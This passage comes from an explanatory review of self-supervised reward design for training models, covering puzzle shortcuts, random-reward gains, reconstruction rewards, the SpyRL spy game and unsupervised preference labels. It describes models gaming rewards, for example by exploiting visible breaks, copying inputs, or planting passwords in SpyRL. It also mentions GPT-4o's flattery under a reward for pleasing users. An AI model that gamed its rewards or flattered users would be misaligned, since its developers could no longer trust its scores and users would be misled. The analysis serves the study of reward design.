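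To confirm this, they trained a network to locate single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the contrast between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321, so the fringes accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre on those images.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) measured how much harm shortcuts do. They trained networks on nine-piece jigsaws, leaving out one protection against shortcuts at a time, and then fine-tuned each network to detect objects.

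| Protection left out | Puzzles solved | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6 |
| Small colour shifts, against lens fringes | 89% | 51.1 |
| Equal brightness and contrast across pieces | 90% | 43.5 |
| Gaps between pieces | 98% | 47.7 |

Without gaps, the network solved more puzzles but learned less about objects. Leaving out the brightness correction did even more harm, although it raised puzzle accuracy by only two points. A developer who watches only the reward could easily miss such a shortcut.

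Later work added other protections. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) blurs the colour information to hide the fringes. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, chose right-angle turns partly because a program can make them by flipping and transposing the pixels, which leaves no visible trace. *Experimenting with Self-Supervision using Rotation Prediction for Image Captioning* (2021) points out that other angles cut off part of the picture. The eight-angle rewards that some teams have tried may reveal part of the answer, because a 45-degree turn leaves empty corners unless the program crops them.

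### Do today's models take shortcuts?

Some current prompts make the old clues unnecessary. Guo and colleagues include the original picture in the prompt, so the policy can find a rotation or place a patch by matching colours and shapes, without knowing where ears belong. Recolouring the patch makes matching harder, but the task still requires only matching.

Wang and colleagues did not test for a shortcut, but their results show stronger signs of one. They trained models on pictures cut into two pieces, which a program either left in order or swapped. The model saw the result as a single image, with or without a gap between the pieces. Swapping the pieces usually leaves a visible break in the middle, so a model could score almost perfectly by giving the order shown when the picture looks whole and the reverse when it has a break.

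This rule works much worse on larger puzzles. Three pieces in a line have six possible orders, and each order has three pairs of pieces, so there are 18 equally likely questions about how two pieces were arranged. The rule gets all three pairs right in the one order where the picture is whole. In the other five orders, it gets only the nine reversed pairs right out of 15, so its overall accuracy is 12/18, or 67%.

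The table compares the rule with two Qwen models that answered directly. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions for questions about two pieces and questions about the full order. They trained every version on two-piece puzzles only.

| Puzzle and question | Guessing | The rule | Trained 3B model | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, their order | 50% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
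| Three in a line, order of two | 50% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Four in a line, order of two | 50% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Four in a square, direction between two | 12.5% | 18.1% | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Three in a line, full order | 16.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| Four in a line, full order | 4.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Four in a square, full order | 4.2% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 9.0% |

Both models score within four points of the rule in every row. These scores suggest that the models had mainly learned to tell whether a picture was shuffled, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the skill generalises to larger puzzles. The evidence is indirect, because another mix of skills could produce the same scores. Reporting accuracy separately for whole and shuffled pictures would largely settle the question.

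The 3-billion-parameter model still gained 3.6 points on other visual tests after this training, so a shortcut doesn't rule out transfer. But the shortcut makes it harder to credit the gain to an understanding of how scenes fit together.

### Right answers that earn nothing

Gidaris and colleagues acknowledge that rotation is ambiguous for pictures that show only round objects. *Experimenting with Self-Supervision using Rotation Prediction for Image Captioning* adds flowers and some sea creatures as examples. Partial symmetry also causes ambiguity. A king of hearts playing card looks the same upside down, so a policy can narrow the angle to two options but will be right only half the time.

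Ordinary photographs with no clear orientation seem to be rare. Xie and colleagues' model eventually answered 99.7% of rotation questions correctly. A model can only guess among four angles on such pictures and gets three quarters of them wrong, so they made up at most about 0.4% of the test. *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary Clean Labels* (2019) also considers the problem negligible when a network learns rotation alongside another task. The problem could be much worse for satellite or microscope images, which often have no natural "up".

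A program can find many of the pictures that have no clear orientation. *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) trains a network to predict rotation and measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the four angles. If the probabilities are too even, the method treats the picture as having no clear orientation. A developer could drop such pictures before training, but might also drop some difficult ones that would have taught the policy something.

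Image patches are often ambiguous. When the task was to predict which of eight positions one patch occupied relative to another, the network was right 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People did about as well as the network. Doersch and colleagues suspected that the task was almost impossible for many patches. But using only patches from inside labelled objects raised the network's accuracy to just 39.2%, so blank sky and grass can't fully explain the errors.

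In a jigsaw task, a model cannot identify the right order if two pieces are similar and another allowed order differs only by swapping them. Noroozi and Favaro reduced this problem by choosing orders that differed from one another in many positions. With 1,000 allowed orders, raising the average number of differences from four to eight increased puzzle accuracy from 54% to 71% and the detection score from 50.2 to 53.2.

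Suppose three pieces of a nine-piece jigsaw show identical blue sky, and a policy places the other six correctly. It can arrange the sky in six ways, all of which restore the picture perfectly:

- An exact-match rule rewards only one of the six, so the policy earns an average of 1/6, or 0.17.
- A rule that rewards the share of pieces in their recorded places gives an average of 7/9, or 0.78, because one of the three sky pieces lands in its recorded place on average.

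Partial credit reduces the penalty for this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Comparing the restored picture with the original would be a better check than comparing two lists of piece numbers.

Text has the same problem whenever several words fit a gap. Suppose half of writers would complete "The meeting was ___ until Monday" with "postponed", 30% with "delayed" and 20% with "deferred". If the original text uses "deferred" and the policy samples "postponed" four times and "deferred" once, GRPO gives "deferred" an advantage of +2 and each "postponed" −0.5, although both words are right.

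Over many similar sentences, an exact-match reward favours the most common word. Suppose writers use "postponed" 50% of the time and two other words 30% and 20% of the time. A policy that uses the three words at those rates matches the text 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, of the time, while one that always answers "postponed" matches it 50% of the time. The reward therefore trains the policy to abandon good alternatives, much as a majority vote does. Ordinary next-token training has the opposite effect, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word.

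### When the skill stays on the puzzle

Even a policy that solves a well-designed puzzle without shortcuts may learn something useful only for that puzzle. Gidaris and colleagues trained a network with five blocks of layers to recognise image rotations, then used each block's output to classify small pictures of animals and vehicles. Accuracy was 89.8% with the second block's output but only 50.4% with the fifth's. They suggest that the later layers had become specialised for rotation.

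In pretraining, researchers can discard or retrain the layers that specialise in the self-supervised puzzle. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning usually keeps the whole network, so those same layers also help produce the answers to people's questions. This may be one reason Guo and colleagues' contrastive task could lower a model's MMBench score even though the model earned the full reward within about 50 steps.

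Guo and colleagues hope that written reasoning will connect what the policy learns from pictures with its wider reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues' results show no sign that two-piece jigsaws required such reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98.8% of them when it answered directly and 96.8% when it reasoned first. An older 2-billion-parameter model solved 98.6% when it answered directly and 70.3% when it reasoned first.

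In one example, a photograph of a beach game was cut into upper and lower pieces. The policy wrote that the lower piece showed a player's upper body and belonged on top, then correctly answered that it belonged underneath. The reward reinforced both the mistaken reasoning and the right answer. Rewarding such responses can make a policy's reasoning less consistent with its answers while its accuracy improves, as Wang and colleagues found.

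Words such as "recheck" and "reevaluate" became more common during training, but that doesn't mean the policy was checking its work. A more direct test would be to replace the reasoning with text that supports the other answer and see whether the policy changes its answer. Reasoning may also help more when a model can manipulate the pieces. In a small informal trial, OpenAI's o3, which had access to tools, could solve four-piece puzzles that the other models could not.

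### Better scores from random rewards

Training can improve a model's scores even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewards for format alone, and even for wrong answers, also produced gains.

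Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the model's release.

Shao's team proposed that GRPO's clipping rule stops the effects of random rewards from cancelling out, as they should when the rewards favour no answer on average. With a 20% limit, the training objective stops improving once a token's probability rises from 10% to 12%. A token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The rule therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, and the policy drifts towards what it already does most. For this Qwen model, that meant reasoning in the style of computer code, which the team linked to its better maths scores.

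Other researchers doubt that this bias is large enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probabilities. It also warns that changing the prompt format can substantially change the starting score of Qwen's maths models.

Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also attributes the effect to training that activates memorised answers.

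*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found a third contributor. Random and wrong rewards helped the base Qwen model but did little for a version already trained to follow instructions. The researchers think an unfamiliar prompt format had lowered the base model's starting score. Part of its gain may therefore come from getting used to the prompt, which probably also explains some of the largest gains from picture puzzles.

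Memorisation and prompt format may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on the instruction "Solve the math problem" followed by randomly chosen tokens, and decided each reward by coin toss. After 500 steps, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a sharply different result. The prompts contained no mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had abilities it wasn't using. The paper proposes random-reward training as a way to measure them.

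Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. For anyone testing a new reward, the size of the effect matters more than its cause, because a random reward can add more than 20 points and most gains from self-supervised rewards are under 5.

### Which controls would make a gain convincing?

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
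| Random rewards on the same puzzles, given as often as the real policy earns them | Gains that any reinforcement learning on these prompts would produce |
| A reward for the required format only | Gains from giving answers that the test program can read |
| Supervised training on the same puzzles and answers | Gains from seeing the puzzles that don't depend on a reward |
| The same experiment on several model families | Gains that depend on one family's unused abilities or memorised tests |

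A study should run the random-reward control several times, because chance decides which answers each run reinforces. It should also remove suspected clues and check how this affects both the puzzle score and transfer to other tasks. Noroozi and Favaro ran the reverse test by adding clues.

Wang and colleagues included supervised training and more than one model family, and their results show why the format control matters too. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen base model they trained learned only to format its answers correctly. Its reward rose quickly, but its accuracy never passed the 50% it would get by guessing.

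Format could also have affected their results on other tests. After training on two-piece jigsaws, the InternVL2.5-2B model's average score rose from 61.1% to 71.0%. About 8 of those 10 points came from 200 questions about counting vehicles, on which its score rose from 51.0% to 83.5%. Putting two halves of a photograph in order is unlikely to teach a model to count, and the researchers had no format-only run to compare with.

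Guo and colleagues tested a second model family, Gemma, but did not test random rewards, format-only rewards or supervised training on the puzzles. All four of their tasks raised Gemma's MMBench score by about the same amount. Finding a picture's rotation and deciding whether two views come from the same picture require different skills, so the similar gains could come from something the four training runs shared, such as practice with the answer format.

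## Can rewards without a judge cover open-ended answers and values?

Suppose a student writes to a chatbot, "I failed my nursing exam this morning and I can't stop crying. What happens now?" One reply explains how to register for the resit. Another gives the same facts, but first says how much this must hurt after so much work and asks whether anyone is with the student. Both replies are accurate, but a labeler who prefers the second provides information about what a person in that state needs.

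A rotation reward can't measure this, because it is calculated without the reply to the student. A brisk policy and a gentle one get the same reward if both identify a 90-degree turn.

Text comes closer, because people have written many replies to others in distress. A program could hide one of these replies in a forum thread and reward the policy for predicting it, but this would teach the policy what people on that forum usually write, which may be dismissive. It could instead reward replies that make a later "thank you, that helped" more probable. But then a developer has chosen gratitude as the goal, and GPT-4o's flattery showed how badly a reward for pleasing users can turn out. Unlabelled text contains plenty of evidence about what people value, including that they disagree, but it doesn't settle which of those values a chatbot should act on.

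### Recovering the question from the answer

One way to narrow the gap is to score the policy's output by how well a model can work back from it to the input. She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, do this in four steps:

1. A program divides the input into a known part and a part to recover.
2. The policy answers the full question.
3. The model gets the answer and the known part, and tries to work out the rest.
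4. The reward is higher the closer this attempt comes to the original.

For example, suppose a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, and the policy has to give the total. If it answers 8, the model can subtract the 3 red balls and recover the 5 blue ones. If it answers 9, the model gets 6 blue balls instead of 5, so the policy gets no reward. A model that made matching mistakes in the addition and the subtraction would still be rewarded.

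For many questions, though, several answers, or none, lead back to the hidden number. She and her colleagues kept a question only if exactly one of the model's sampled answers led back to it. Without this filter, average scores fell by 3.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

In maths, the reward worked about as well as an answer key. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same questions with each reward, and both versions reached about 35% accuracy by step 600. *R-C2* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues) uses a similar loop for questions about pictures. The model infers a question from its answer, switches between the visual and written versions of the content, and checks whether it gets the same answer.

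For translation, DuPO translates the output back and compares the result with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter translation model's average score on COMET, a learned measure of quality, from 87.0 to 89.1 across 756 language directions. The team also collected 7,000 translated entries from the development set of the benchmark it tested on, so the gain may not come from unlabelled text alone. Human experts gave the trained model 3.67 out of 4, about the same as GPT-4o, but they didn't rate the untrained model, so their ratings don't measure how much the training helped.

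One of the paper's examples shows how much this reward depends on wording. For an English sentence beginning "As knowledge of Greek declined", one Chinese translation scores 82 because it translates back into English almost word for word. Another comes back as "As understanding of the Greek language gradually fades" and scores 16 for the whole sentence. She et al. attribute the low score to a change in meaning, but most of the meaning survives, and Chinese verbs don't mark the tense that changed. They acknowledge elsewhere that a correct German translation can lose reward because "quick" comes back as "fast".

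### Why completeness can reward copying

A reconstruction reward measures how much of the input can be recovered from the output, so the surest way to score well is to repeat the input. A model asked to translate an English sentence could leave it in English and still allow perfect reconstruction, unless a separate rule checks the language. A model asked to summarize a report could reproduce the whole report. The reply that best preserves the student's message would mention the nursing exam, the morning and the crying, but could do so without offering any comfort or advice.

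She and colleagues leave creative writing to future work. They suggest hiding part of the user's instructions, such as the theme or tone, and trying to recover it from the finished piece. This would test whether the policy followed the instruction, though a story that should be melancholy could pass by using the word "melancholy". The test also works only for a tone the user requested, and the student didn't ask for gentleness.

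*Cycle Consistency as Reward* (Bahng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies reconstruction to captions. An image generator makes a picture from each caption, and a program measures how closely the picture resembles the original photograph. Of two captions, the one that produces the closer match is preferred. Unlike the contrastive reward that improved captions as judged by GPT-4o, this reward scores the captions themselves. The team also ran the process in reverse, from a written prompt to a picture and back to text, and then trained a reward model, CycleReward, on 866,000 of the resulting comparisons.

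CycleReward agreed with human preferences 65% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also more accurate than the raw reconstruction scores. In one case, the generator turned a description of a red bird into a typical bird picture that looked more like a photograph of a blue bird. The raw score was therefore higher for the blue bird, but the reward model, trained on many comparisons, scored the red one higher.

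The version trained on captions still tends to prefer longer captions. Bahng and colleagues accept that their reward mainly measures how much information is preserved, and that people also care about style and beauty. For example, a photographer who wants a six-word exhibition caption needs most of the information left out.

### A writing game with a hidden role

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, try to give open-ended writing a checkable answer. RLSVR stands for reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards. The idea is to turn a task into a game that contains a secret, so that a program can check whether players discover it. Their version, SpyRL, works like the party game *Who Is the Spy?*

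Five copies of a model each write a story or summary. Four, the civilians, see the full input. The fifth, the spy, sees a version with a passage missing, usually 20% of the text. All five then read the results and vote for the player they think is the spy. A vote earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive:

- spy's reward = −β × (spy's votes − civilians' average votes)
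- civilian's reward = (β / 4) × (spy's votes − civilians' average votes) − λ × (own votes − civilians' average votes)

The weights β and λ set how much each comparison matters. With both at 1, three votes for the spy and two for one civilian give these rewards:

| Writer | Votes received | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Suspected civilian | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three civilians | 0 | +1.125 |

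The rewards add up to zero. Because the spy has the harder job, training compares each writer's reward with the running average for its role. With this adjustment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%, but without it the average fell to 37.5%.

Training alternates between the voters and the writers. The voters train until they find the spy about 90% of the time, and then the writers train until the voters fail too often. When the voters were kept fixed, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.3% after 100 rounds, compared with 79.5% for the full method.

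### Which part of the game can a program check?

A program can check the votes in SpyRL because the spy's identity is known, but it can't check whether a story is good. The writers' reward comes from the voters' opinions, and a comment in the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". SpyRL therefore still has an AI judge, but that judge was trained against a known answer, which is an advantage over an untested judge.

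All four civilians saw the full input, so every vote against a civilian is a mistake. If the voters were perfect, the civilians would all receive the same reward, whether their stories were brilliant or dull. The game can therefore rank fully informed writers only through the voters' errors, and the known answer can't show whether weaker stories draw more of those errors.

Wang and colleagues compared votes with GPT-4o's quality rankings in 100 games, and writers with more votes tended to rank lower. But the spy has less information and should attract more votes, so the spy's results could account for much of this pattern. Repeating the comparison among civilians alone would be a better test.

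The results on writing are nevertheless good. Ten PhD students ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them, and they placed the trained 4-billion-parameter model above the untrained one on 80% of prompts from one set and 85% from another. Part of the improvement may come from human taste written into the game's prompt, which called for subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery.

The skills a model gained also depended on the material it was trained on. In story comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a model trained on the summarisation game won 59% of the time against its untrained version, while one trained on the maths game won only 41%.

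Suppose five copies play the game with the student's message, and the spy's version lacks "I can't stop crying". A reply that ignores the crying looks suspicious, so the game could usefully teach the policy to notice distress. But "Crying won't change your result" and a kind reply are equally good proof that the writer saw the whole message. Civilians could also learn to quote a fixed part of the input as a password, since the spy can't quote what it hasn't seen. The human rankings suggest that such passwords didn't dominate the published runs, but the rules don't prevent them.

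### The same model with different rewards

A few experiments compare these rewards with preference labels or AI judges on the same kind of model.

| Model and task | Alternative reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for images and text (Bahng and colleagues) | Human labels on the same dataset | Human labels ahead by 0.7 points on captions and 2.1 on generated images |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, questions about pictures (Bahng and colleagues) | GPT-4V's labels | Reconstruction ahead on two caption tests, GPT-4V ahead on five other tests |
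| Stable Diffusion 1.5, image generation (Bahng and colleagues) | Human labels | Reconstruction ahead on six measures, behind on three, level on one |
| Story writing (Wang and colleagues) | Rubric scores from Qwen3.5-27B | SpyRL won 59% and 56% of comparisons on two sets of prompts |
| Story writing (Wang and colleagues) | Rubric scores from GPT-4o | SpyRL won 49% and 48% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, because Bahng and colleagues used the same network design and dataset and changed the source of the labels. Reconstruction came close to human labels without beating them. In the second row, the training data also differed. The GPT-4V dataset covered conversation and reasoning, while the reconstruction dataset covered only captions. GPT-4V's labels raised the conversation score from 73.1 to 76.4, and reconstruction raised it to 74.1. The image-generation tests mostly measured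 whether a picture matched its prompt, so they are weak evidence of whether people found it attractive.

SpyRL's near tie with the GPT-4o rubric is encouraging because the rubric runs cost about $900 in judge fees. SpyRL was slightly ahead on novelty and emotion and behind on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o also judged the final comparison and may have favoured the model it had helped train. On the other hand, the rubric models trained for 50 rounds, while SpyRL's standard run lasted 100. People didn't judge these particular comparisons.

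No study appears to have trained two copies of one chatbot on the same conversations, one with a reward computed from the data and the other with human preference labels, and then had people judge which was kinder, safer and more honest. This comparison would matter most for the student.

### Preference labels without people

The nearest published test uses a model's own labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The labels can record which of two replies is better, so unlike a rotation reward, they can capture a preference for the gentle reply. A reward model then learns from the labels in the usual way.

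In its first account of the method, Anthropic reported that such a reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench. Anthropic then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a Claude preference model favoured over the human-supervised version. In a later experiment, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched its human-supervised counterpart.

This is the best evidence that developers can do without human labels on individual answers, but it doesn't show that they can do without a judge, because the reward model still scores each answer using a model's judgments. The method also relies on values that the model learned from human writing. Labels that always favour the gentle reply can be as consistent as labels that always favour the brisk one, so the result depends on which preference the model already leans towards. If a crisis line requires every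 reply to ask about immediate danger first, the model can't learn that rule from consistency alone.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply the same algorithm to moral judgments on three benchmarks. They chose it partly because people follow different moral frameworks, which makes correct answers hard to define. Evaluating the method raises the same difficulty, because someone must decide which moral judgments are correct before a benchmark can be scored.

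### Replace the labels or prepare for them?

Yang and colleagues argue that people can't keep evaluating answers one by one as models produce longer and harder work. Human labels on such work may also contain errors that more labels won't fix. Their proposal reduces the number of answers people must judge, but they expect human intent to remain essential through objectives, safety constraints and independent audits.

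They also warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit the less independent evidence it rests on, and that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by outside standards stops improving. SpyRL's writers and voters face this risk because each learns from the other. Occasional human ratings from outside the game would help detect it.

A more modest approach is to use self-supervised rewards to train skills and leave the choice between acceptable answers to preference training. This division fits what the rewards can measure. Skills such as noticing every detail in a message and keeping facts intact help a policy write a good reply. But training one skill can damage another, as the maths game damaged writing, so a developer would need to test the policy's ordinary answers after each stage.

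Staged training already exists in simpler forms. *ViSS-R1* put video puzzles before labelled questions. RLP came before supervised training and training on checked answers, although that later training shrank its advantage. Putting preference training last gives people's choices the final influence on the policy. This seems sensible for values, but there is little direct evidence on the best order.

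Developers can also combine rewards in one stage. For each translation, *Better Literary Translation* (2026) adds a BLEU score to a preference-trained reward model's score, which is typically between −3 and 3, and subtracts 5 if the format is wrong. The reward model scores literary quality, while a program can check the format.

When scores are added, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a cold reply to the student scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for preference, while a kind one scores 0.3 and 0.8. The cold reply wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If completeness is instead a minimum requirement, set at 0.25, both replies pass and the kind one wins on preference. A person still has to set that minimum, and once the policy learns to pass it easily, training will optimize only the preference score, including any errors in it.
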